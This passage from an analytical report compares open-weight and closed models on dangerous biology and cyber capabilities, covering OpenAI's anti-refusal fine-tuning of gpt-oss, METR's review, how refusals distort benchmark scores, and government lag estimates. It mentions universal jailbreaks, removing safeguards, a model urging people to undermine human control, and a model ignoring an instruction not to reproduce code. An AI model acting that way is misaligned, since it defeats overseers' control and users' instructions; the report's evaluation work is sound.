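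On this explanation, the biology comparison with o3 is also fairer than it first appears. Most of gpt-oss's gain came from making it helpful-only and letting it browse, and o3 was also helpful-only and able to browse. o3 lacked the specialist training, but that seems to have mattered less. The three Chinese models could not browse in OpenAI's tests, so they missed one of the two steps that mattered most.

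To check that they had not chosen a poor training method for cybersecurity, the researchers tried several other methods. They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions by a stronger internal model, a precursor of o3. They had gpt-oss propose several next steps at each point and pick the best. They also looked at letting it try again. They reported that none of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

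An attacker with enough patience could do better by retrying, and the study includes an estimate of how much patience it would take. If attempts were independent and each had a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the researchers replaced k with a smaller effective number of attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

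The exponent α, fitted to the data, measures how similar attempts are to each other. At α = 1 they are independent. For example, a hypothetical model with p = 10% would succeed at least once in twelve independent attempts 72% of the time, but only 31% of the time if α were 0.5. The researchers estimate from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. That may be practical for someone searching downloaded source code for flaws, but it would deter an attacker on a live system, where hundreds of failed attempts are likely to attract attention. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the number of attempts used for the main scores, and the researchers call it naive.

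Extra computation helped less in biology. Asking the model a multiple-choice question many times and taking the most common answer did not improve its score.

### The comparison with o4-mini

OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether this had made the model worse at dangerous biology, the researchers compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose training data had not been cut in the same way and which scored about the same on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini on biology and about as well elsewhere.

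The researchers gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss, with the same mix of data, before comparing the two models on biology tests. If they had compared gpt-oss as released with a helpful-only o4-mini, refusals would have lowered the biology score of gpt-oss, and the lower score could easily have been wrongly attributed to data filtering. After the same training, the two models performed similarly, and the researchers described the biology performance of gpt-oss as "not off trend".

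This is a small example of matched elicitation, which was possible because OpenAI had the parameters of both the open and the closed model. Both models also came from one developer and had similar reasoning training, so the same steps were plausibly about equally effective on each. The two elicitation gains in the residual formula should therefore roughly cancel, leaving the difference the researchers were interested in.

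The "trend" consists of only two models, which score about the same on general benchmarks and on biology. A line fitted through many models would be better evidence. Noise could mask a modest effect of the filtering, or some other difference between the models could have offset it. The researchers interpret the result as a sign that filtering brought no easy gains in safety, and suggest that an attacker might not gain much quickly by putting biology data back. Elsewhere they list additional training on the filtered material as something that might still raise the model's score, so they evidently don't consider the question settled.

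The published comparison also matches the models only on the removal of refusals. METR reports that the first draft it received included preliminary results from applying OpenAI's full malicious fine-tuning method to o4-mini. Publishing scores for both gpt-oss and o4-mini after the full method would have given outsiders a second matched comparison that included browsing and specialist training.

### METR's review of the method

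OpenAI asked three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, to comment on the method before it ran the final experiments. They saw an early draft, unpublished details of the training data, and test results from the fine-tuned o4-mini, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and later published its own account, which OpenAI had to approve. METR says these conditions did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to differences between the early draft and the published study at OpenAI's request.

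In its review, METR could make recommendations about elicitation or further tests that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing the weights. The review is therefore evidence about the quality of the method, not an independent measurement.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Two of the six bear directly on elicitation differences. METR asked OpenAI to separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability, and OpenAI showed results for the version with only its refusals removed. METR also asked OpenAI to train on material closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added a synthetic set of faulty protocols to the training data. In addition, METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran every model.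 The six urgent recommendations did not include fine-tuning the competing open models, which is understandable because METR's task was to help determine how dangerous gpt-oss could become.

According to METR, OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, one of three requests for information, and zero of one on mitigations. The difference is probably the request for clear criteria for the High level, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR regards as only partly addressed.

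OpenAI's totals for all three reviewers are harder to reconcile with METR's. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent, and acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. If 17 of the 22 came from METR, the other two reviewers made only five, yet six of the urgent ones would have to be theirs. Presumably OpenAI grouped or labelled some recommendations differently.

One of the urgent recommendations that OpenAI turned down was a reviewer's proposal to score closed models with each refusal counted as zero, then fill in the refused answers from a model that would give them. The result would have shown how much an open model could help an attacker where a closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refused its harmless stand-in questions, except on Gryphon Free Response, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That is a fair point about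 those tests, but it also means that the study provides little evidence about an attacker who uses both kinds of model together.

### Which conclusions survive the unequal treatment

Wallace and colleagues expect "most setup differences to advantage our model", and argue that a model that still outperforms gpt-oss is therefore more capable. The residual formula supports this argument. If gpt-oss had the stronger elicitation, a competitor's true advantage is larger than its measured one, and a competitor with an equal score is also more capable. But if gpt-oss has the higher score, its lead may come entirely from elicitation. For most of these models, the researchers expected gpt-oss to have the stronger elicitation but did not measure whether it did.

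The comparison supports the researchers' conclusion that gpt-oss does not surpass o3. Without any specialist training, o3 scored higher on three of the four internal biology tests, and with such training it would probably also have led on SecureBio's automated tests, where the two models tied. The cyber result is less informative because training added so little that the elicitation difference is probably close to zero, and the 3-point gap is within the uncertainty the researchers describe for such tests. Refusals do not alter these conclusions, since o3 refused only 0.7% of the time.

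The conclusion that gpt-oss adds little to what open models could already do in biology also holds. The unequal treatment strengthens it, because the competing models came close even without browsing or retraining. The version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, emphasizes this point more. Its abstract concludes that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited, whereas the 2025 abstract ended with how the results contributed to the decision to release it. The study offers no such comparison for cyber, because o3 was the only other model in those tests.

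The results do not support ranking gpt-oss first among open models. Wallace and colleagues write that their fine-tuned version is generally the most capable of them, which is true of the scores, but its lead of 3 to 5 points over R1 could disappear if R1 had the same training. TroubleshootingBench is a possible exception, although one test is weak evidence for a ranking. On that test, gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open models even before malicious fine-tuning, and browsing should matter less because the protocols are not online.

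OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss stays below High needs separate support because it concerns the model's absolute capability. Stronger elicitation could only raise the score, and the researchers say theirs may have fallen short because they used small training sets and simple scaffolds and did not try to restore the filtered biology data. They also warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to High without any single release looking important.

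Outsiders cannot tell how far below the High threshold gpt-oss is. When METR asked where the threshold lies, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or explain how it had set them. METR also notes that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests how well a model can find mistakes in a laboratory protocol. The finding that gpt-oss is less capable than o3 is therefore limited reassurance, and much of the case that gpt-oss is below High depends on how well it does on ProtocolQA.

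## Independent tests that had only public access to the closed models

Outsiders test open-weight models partly because the developers' own testing is often limited. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria, and most met none. An independent group can download such a model and run the missing tests itself. But to compare the model with the most capable closed models, it usually has to query them through the same API, with the same safeguards, as any other customer.

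Yong, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) compared the capabilities and refusal rates of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*. They also removed Kimi's refusals with inexpensive fine-tuning, but had only public access to the two closed models and tested them unmodified.

Comparing Kimi as released with the two closed models shows what a user would get from each. Comparing Kimi before and after fine-tuning shows how much its refusals had held back, and the low cost of the fine-tuning matters to policymakers because it shows how small an obstacle those refusals are. Comparing the fine-tuned Kimi with GPT-5.2 is reasonable for estimating risk but lopsided as a comparison of capability, because only Kimi's score includes the gain from fine-tuning.

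*The Safety Gap Toolkit* removed safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes and found that their effective dangerous capabilities grew substantially, especially in the larger models. If closed models behave similarly, testing them through a public API understates the dangerous capabilities of the strongest models most.

### SaferAI's unfinished cyber benchmark

The safety non-profit SaferAI had a more extreme version of the problem when it compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish CyberGym, a cyber benchmark that asks a model to write an input that triggers a known flaw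 in a program.

The same article puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind both closed models on cyber and biology tasks. For Opus 4.7, the cyber comparison can't be based on a complete CyberGym run. The article doesn't specify whether it is based on the runs that finished, another test, or a figure from Anthropic.

A lag of a few months is plausible. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts GLM-5.2 and another open model 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. The security firm Irregular, in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, rates GLM-5.2's cyber skills as roughly equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. But both results are about the frontier in general, and neither includes the missing score for Opus 4.7.

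### How a refused run enters a dataset

Anyone compiling scores from many evaluations has to decide what to record for Opus 4.7. They can count the refused runs as failures, treat them as missing, or use the developer's own figure. The invented example below shows how much this choice matters.

Suppose a cyber test has 200 tasks. An open model attempts all of them and solves 130. A closed model refuses 120 and solves 56 of the 80 it attempts. The open model solves 60 of those same 80. The closed model's developer has published a score of 75%, which it got using its own software and a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

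| What the analyst does | Closed model | Open model | Closed minus open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts refusals as failures | 28% (56 of 200) | 65% (130 of 200) | −37 points |
| Drops the refused tasks for the closed model only | 70% (56 of 80) | 65% (130 of 200) | +5 points |
| Drops the refused tasks for both models | 70% (56 of 80) | 75% (60 of 80) | −5 points |
| Uses the developer's figure | 75% | 65% (130 of 200) | +10 points |

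The closed model is anywhere from 37 points behind to 10 points ahead, depending on how the refused tasks are scored. The two ways of dropping those tasks put different models ahead. The refused tasks were harder here (the open model solved only 58% of them), so dropping them for the closed model alone gives it an easier test. Dropping them for both models is fairer, but it requires task-by-task results, and an analyst with a calibration set of thirty models would have to rescore all thirty on the same 80 tasks. Those 80 tasks may also be the least dangerous ones, which would make them a poor basis for conclusions about danger.

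Counting refusals as failures does the most damage to a check for misreporting. Suppose the trend model predicts 65% for the closed model. If the analyst scores refusals as zero, the residual is −1.56 in log-odds, more than twice the honest developer's shortfall in the earlier illustration. If the analyst drops the refused tasks, the residual is +0.23. An analyst who didn't know about the refusals could accuse the developer of hiding a capability when it had only built a model that refuses some of the tasks.

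Leaving the whole cell blank avoids that mistake, but it drops the developers with the strictest safeguards from the comparison, so the closed models that remain are the more permissive ones. An analyst cannot fix this by predicting the missing score from the model's other results. The predicted score lies on the trend by construction, so its residual is zero and provides no evidence about the developer.

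Using the developer's figure has a similar weakness if the purpose is to check the developer, because it treats the number being checked as an outside measurement. Even if the developer reported the number honestly, it reflects stronger elicitation than the outside groups' results in the neighbouring cells.

The safest course is to record whether the model solved the task, tried and failed, or refused on each run, and then to publish both r, the share of tasks it attempted, and s, its success rate on those. If refusals count as zeros, the score is r × s. If the model had attempted every task, its score would have been between r × s and r × s + (1 − r). For the closed model in the example, r is 40% and s is 70%, so the range is 28% to 88%. A range that wide is of little use for ranking models, but it accurately reflects what the test found.

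### Blocked questions in a biology test

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) provides measured results of this kind. Agarwal worked alone and made the logs public. The audit covers Moonshot's later open-weight model Kimi K3 and includes several other models for comparison. One of them is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Agarwal tested on the 1,273 biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

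A filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions. Sonnet answered 65.1% of the remaining 516 correctly. With blocked questions counted as wrong, it scored 26.4%, barely better than guessing. That score alone would suggest that Sonnet knows almost nothing about dangerous biology. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 85.0% in the same audit.

By the formula above, Sonnet's score without the filter would lie between 26.4% and 85.9%. The top of that range is slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro's 86.7% and Kimi K3's 88.9%. This doesn't establish that the two open-weight models know more hazardous biology than Sonnet does, because the top of the range may be too low. Sonnet's 65.1% on the unblocked questions is oddly low for a recent model, since GPT-4o gets most of the test's questions right. The unblocked questions may have been harder, or Sonnet may have declined some of them and the grading software marked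 those as wrong. If Sonnet declined some, its score without the filter could be higher than 85.9%. The calculation only works if the tester counts every refusal, whether it comes from a filter or from the model.

The problem can affect capability scales as well as raw scores. Agarwal used a version of CAISI's item response model to estimate the abilities of Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Pro from their answers, and Sonnet ranked lowest. The fit covered all 1,273 questions, so it apparently counted the blocked ones as wrong answers. If so, Sonnet's estimated ability partly reflects how much the filter blocks.

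Testers can encounter filtering even with an open-weight model if they use the developer's hosted service. When Agarwal sent the WMDP questions to Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service, 93.1% of the responses came back empty. In the same audit, K3 tried to persuade people to undermine human control in 7% of cases on Moonshot's service and 95% on another company's servers, though the host, the filter and the use of step-by-step reasoning all differed between the two. An analyst who labels a score "open-weight" should therefore check whether the tester ran the weights or queried the developer's filtered product.

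Testers who rely on public access can also lose their accounts. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's API key for prohibited biological use after the audit sent WMDP questions and other biology material through the API. The runs had already finished, so no results were lost, but a tester who loses access halfway through a benchmark will have more missing values that are unrelated to capability.

### Borrowed scores and the software around the model

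Scores on CyberGym depend heavily on the choice of scaffold, which makes using a developer's figure for a refused benchmark more of a problem. Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) compares two results for GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, on the benchmark's 1,507 tasks. The model scored 68.7% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the scaffold, and 84.0% in the lab's own Atuin system. The lab attributes the 68.7% figure to Z.ai.

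That is a gap of 15.3 percentage points for the same model, or about 150 points on CAISI's capability scale. Replacing GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2 inside Atuin added only 0.8 points, which is within the sampling error for a test of this size. Tencent was promoting its own system, and a score near 85% leaves less room for a better model to score higher. Even so, if SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 and the figure borrowed for Opus 4.7 came from different scaffolds, the difference between the scaffolds could easily be larger than the difference between the models.

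Other tests of GLM-5.2 support the same conclusion. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports the security company Semgrep's results on finding a common kind of access-control flaw. GLM-5.2 had an F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are correct, of 39%. Two Claude Code set-ups scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's purpose-built pipeline scored between 53% and 61%. In a hacking contest run by another company, Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges and tied some closed-model set-ups, while Claude Opus in Graphistry's own harness solved 35. A lead of seven on only 59 challenges is weak evidence about the models, and the harness could account for the whole lead.

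### What a member of the public can get

None of this undermines the main finding in SaferAI's evaluation, which is about refusals. GLM-5.2 will attempt an offensive-cyber task when asked, while Opus 4.7 will usually refuse the same request. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", and for an ordinary user that is right. A model that is some months behind but always complies may be more useful to a criminal than a better model that declines.

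For this purpose, it is correct to count a refusal as zero help. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) takes this approach on a public scoreboard of nine AI developers. One of its cyber tests rates each reply on a scale from a flat refusal to a complete answer with working code. Anthropic has the highest overall safety score, at 73.5, and the French developer Mistral has the lowest, at 17.9. Such ratings would be misleading as measures of capability in a trend model, because a weak model that tries to help and a strong one that refuses can both produce a harmless reply.

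What members of the public can get from a closed model also depends on how hard they try to bypass its safeguards. The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A test that uses only plain requests would make these two models look safer than they are. The developer of a closed model can patch a jailbreak after someone reports it, so the result holds only for the date of the test.

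### Which model is more capable underneath

When Opus 4.7 refuses a CyberGym task, testers can't tell whether it could have solved it. A failed attempt is much more informative. Irregular reports that GLM-5.2 solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, but often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of the break-in before going off track. These failures should count as zeros in the data because GLM-5.2 tried the tasks and fell short, at least with the scaffold Irregular gave it.

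The absence of refusals doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, also refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and it completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* contrasts this with nine of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but notes that the tests were not identical. The gap is large enough that Astra is very probably the stronger model, but the difference between the two percentages isn't a precise measure of how much stronger. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which makes the score too high if a tester misses it.

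A closed developer is better placed to make the comparison, because it can download a rival's open weights and has full control of its own model. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic keeps restricted. That gap is much smaller than the one Irregular's figures suggest between GLM-5.3 and Astra, but the closed model and the task were different. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and an outsider with only public access can't repeat the Mythos half of the test.

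## Government comparisons of open and closed models on cyber tasks

The US agency CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both compared open and closed models on cyber tasks, and officials and journalists quote the results as the number of months by which open models trail closed ones. Developers will switch off their filters for government institutes, which gives the institutes better access to closed models than most outside testers have. The institutes could also retrain open-weight models without permission, but in their published comparisons they have tested these models as released. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, by contrast, the open model received the most elicitation.

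### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used the FP8 version, which stores each parameter in eight bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. Because CAISI ran the model itself, any filter on Z.ai's service could not affect the results.

CAISI accessed the closed models (Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) through cloud APIs. For the capability tests, only their system-level safeguards were disabled. CAISI did not test any model, open or closed, with its refusal training removed.

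| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (cyber) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each of 16 milestones, from triggering a crash to running code of its choice. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

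This comparison is fairly well matched, because switching off a closed model's filters puts it in the same condition as a self-hosted open model. CAISI also ran its agentic tests with the same basic scaffold, a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, and fine-tuned none of the models.

Refusals could still have lowered the scores, but probably not GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI used ten of the ExploitBench tasks to test safeguards, although it refused most openly malicious requests in a separate test. CAISI gives no refusal rates for the closed models with their filters off. If their training made those models refuse some tasks, the comparison is biased in GLM-5.2's favour.

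CAISI did not train GLM-5.2 further on exploit tasks, though the model's users are free to do so. The scores therefore compare the two models as their developers built them, and may understate what an attacker could get from GLM-5.2. The size of any understatement is hard to guess. Extra cyber training added almost nothing to gpt-oss, but OpenAI had already trained that model heavily on agentic work.

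If better elicitation had added 0.6 in log-odds, the figure used in the earlier illustrations, GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score would have risen from 21.4% to about 33%, still below Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 would need a gain of about 0.8 to match Opus 4.8 and about 1.6 to match Mythos Preview. These conversions are rough because ExploitBench gives partial credit, but the ranking on this test looks fairly safe unless someone has a much better way of eliciting GLM-5.2's capabilities.

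The time lag is less certain. CAISI puts GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it, in February 2026. But CAISI does not list Opus 4.6 among the models whose filters were off for the capability tests. If the filters were on, they may have blocked some tasks and lowered its score, in which case the true lag is longer than four months.

### Checking the set-up against the developer's own results

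CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without Z.ai's recommended prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. With the prompt, the model scored between 95.5% and 98.6%, so close to the top that a few points are a large effect. If the 5–10% means percentage points, the prompt raised the log-odds of a correct answer by between 0.8 and 2.2. It probably put the answers in a form that the grading software could read, or stopped the model from trailing off before it gave one, since it can hardly have made the model better at mathematics.

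To rule out errors in its set-up, CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test, and on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition. The matching scores make it unlikely that CAISI had misconfigured the model or that the FP8 format had damaged it. But both are question-and-answer tests, so they would not reveal whether a scaffold mishandles the model's tool calls, a fault that would show up only in agentic tasks. Z.ai had published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, so CAISI had no developer score to check its cyber set-up against.

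The reproduction is also a direct test of whether Z.ai misreported the two scores it covers. CAISI could run the same weights rather than rely on a trend model to judge whether the figures were plausible. An outsider who doubts a closed developer's figure can make the same check only if the developer supplies the version it tested.

CAISI's results fit less well with Z.ai's broader claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability is roughly between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's "under similar token consumption". On PortBench, where a model rewrites command-line tools in a different programming language, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in CAISI's May report on the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026).

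One possible reason is that GLM-5.2 was trained on public benchmark problems or very similar ones. CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it private, whereas anyone can read the problems in SWE-Bench Verified. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.6 by only about four points on SWE-Bench Verified but by 18 on PortBench, which is the pattern contamination would produce. The comparison with Opus 4.8 doesn't show this pattern, because the gap is about 0.8 in log-odds on both tests.

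Elicitation could also explain part of the disagreement. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Tencent's CyberGym results for GLM-5.1 showed that changing the scaffold alone can shift the score of a model in this family by 15 points. If Z.ai tested GLM-5.2 in a coding tool that suits it and CAISI used a generic loop, both could have reported accurate scores. Alternatively, GLM-5.2 may just be bad at porting tools between languages. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but running GLM-5.2 on PortBench with Z.ai's preferred scaffold would help.

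A similar disagreement had arisen over DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. DeepSeek's own results suggested the model was about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI's suggested about eight. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond here too, and it had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. It found the model behind mainly on tests DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench and the capture-the-flag set. The choice of benchmarks can evidently create a six-month difference even if every score is correct.

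### AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering or cryptography. Eighteen were suitable for a technically minded beginner, eight for an expert with ten or more years of experience, and the rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier.

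AISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's Jack Clark, used the same results to place the DeepSeek model somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so on that reading the lag could be up to about eight months. Major closed models come out weeks or months apart, and a small change in an open model's score can change which one it matches, shifting the estimated lag by that much.

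AISI's other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below Sonnet 4.5, which had never been at the frontier. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few simulated networks like this one. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

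The longer lag on the range could therefore partly reflect elicitation. A scaffold that keeps better notes for the model might fix a planning problem but would do little to make up for a missing skill.

AISI acknowledges that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates open weight models' maximum capability", because it didn't look for elicitation methods or optimisations specific to them. "Slightly" is AISI's judgement, since measuring the shortfall would have required looking for those methods. AISI also doesn't specify whether the closed models in this comparison had their safeguards on, so the results may underestimate their capability too.

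AISI did check two other possible sources of error. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past this by asking again. AISI also reran the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task. Each open model still matched the same closed models, so the lower token limit evidently did not hold the open models back on the short tasks.

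Models can also be compared fairly at equal cost instead of equal token limits. At list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek. AISI averaged its range results over ten runs for every model, which is a sensible way to compare capability per token, but an attacker with a fixed budget would care more about the best of 70 attempts. On a live network, that many attempts would probably alert the defenders.

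If these open-model scores were used for calibration, the trend line would be too low and could hide an understated closed-model score, as in the second earlier illustration.

Z.ai's next release gives some idea of what further training could have added to GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3, released two months after GLM-5.2, "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2", and that all the gains came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. In Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks, GLM-5.2 had solved nothing, while GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios. So the same base model could support considerably more cyber skill than GLM-5.2 showed in July. The improvement probably overstates what AISI's approach missed, because few attackers could match Z.ai's training effort and much of what it added was probably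 new skill.

### What an elicitation difference is worth in months

An evaluator estimates a lag in months by finding the date when closed models first reached the open model's score. If the open model received weaker elicitation, its score is too low and the evaluator picks a date that is too early. The size of the error is

error in months = elicitation difference ÷ monthly gain of the closed frontier,

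with both quantities in log-odds. As an illustration, suppose the frontier gains 0.3 a month and the open model received 0.6 less elicitation than the closed ones. The lag is then two months too long. Applied to AISI's estimate, this would turn a lag of four to seven months into one of two to five.

The monthly gain of 0.3 is realistic, but the pace has been very uneven. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave the model 800 points on its scale of overall capability, about level with GPT-5. It gave Opus 4.6 999 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. One unit of log-odds is about 174 points, so these scores give approximate rates of gain.

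| Period | Points gained | Months | Gain per month, in log-odds | Value of a 0.6 difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 199 | 6 | 0.19 | 3.1 months |
| Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 261 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.8 months |
| Whole period | 460 | 8 | 0.33 | 1.8 months |

These rates cover all subjects, not just cyber, and Opus 4.6 may not have been the strongest closed model in February. Even so, the same elicitation difference could equal three months of progress in a slow period and less than one month in a fast period. GLM-5.2's cyber skills are about level with those of Opus 4.6, which came just before the steep rise. If cyber skills rose as steeply, better elicitation would probably shorten GLM-5.2's lag by less than the two months in the illustration.

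The uneven pace also means that a lag in months can shrink while the gap in capability grows. By the time GLM-5.2 caught up with Opus 4.6, the closed frontier had advanced to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI describes those advances as among the largest jumps it has recorded. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match them.

Some evaluators instead measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete reliably. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months for cyber tasks, at 80% reliability. At that rate, elicitation that doubles the length of task a model can complete is equivalent to 4.7 months of progress. AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months the previous November, which would have made the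 same improvement equivalent to eight months of progress.

Errors of this size matter because the lead has become part of the argument over slowing down AI development. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of the research institute GovAI discusses an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. On that view, overestimating the lead by two months would allow a slowdown two months too long. Qian doubts that any particular figure would settle the argument. The people she spoke to in Washington couldn't tell her how large a lead would be enough, and she thinks perceived threats influence them more than benchmarks do.

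### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before that deadline, so they tested an open-weight model without its weights. They ran only some of their cyber tests and attribute this to how the model was hosted. They again tested the American closed models with system-level safeguards disabled.

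On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The other nine must have averaged about step 15, so the overall average does not show what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly. One success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

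K3, an open model, completed the same range about three months after GPT-5.5's release in April. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in six. K3 was therefore not far behind in being able to finish the range at all. The gap in average steps suggests a longer lag, but the average is a rough measure because some steps are much harder than others.

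K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports 76.2% for the leading American models. The most severe outcome in that test is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. K3 never achieved it in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20. A gain of 0.6 in log-odds from better elicitation would raise K3's score to about 46%. The gap between K3 and the leading models is 1.9, more than three times that size, so the finding that K3 was well behind on exploit development is probably right.

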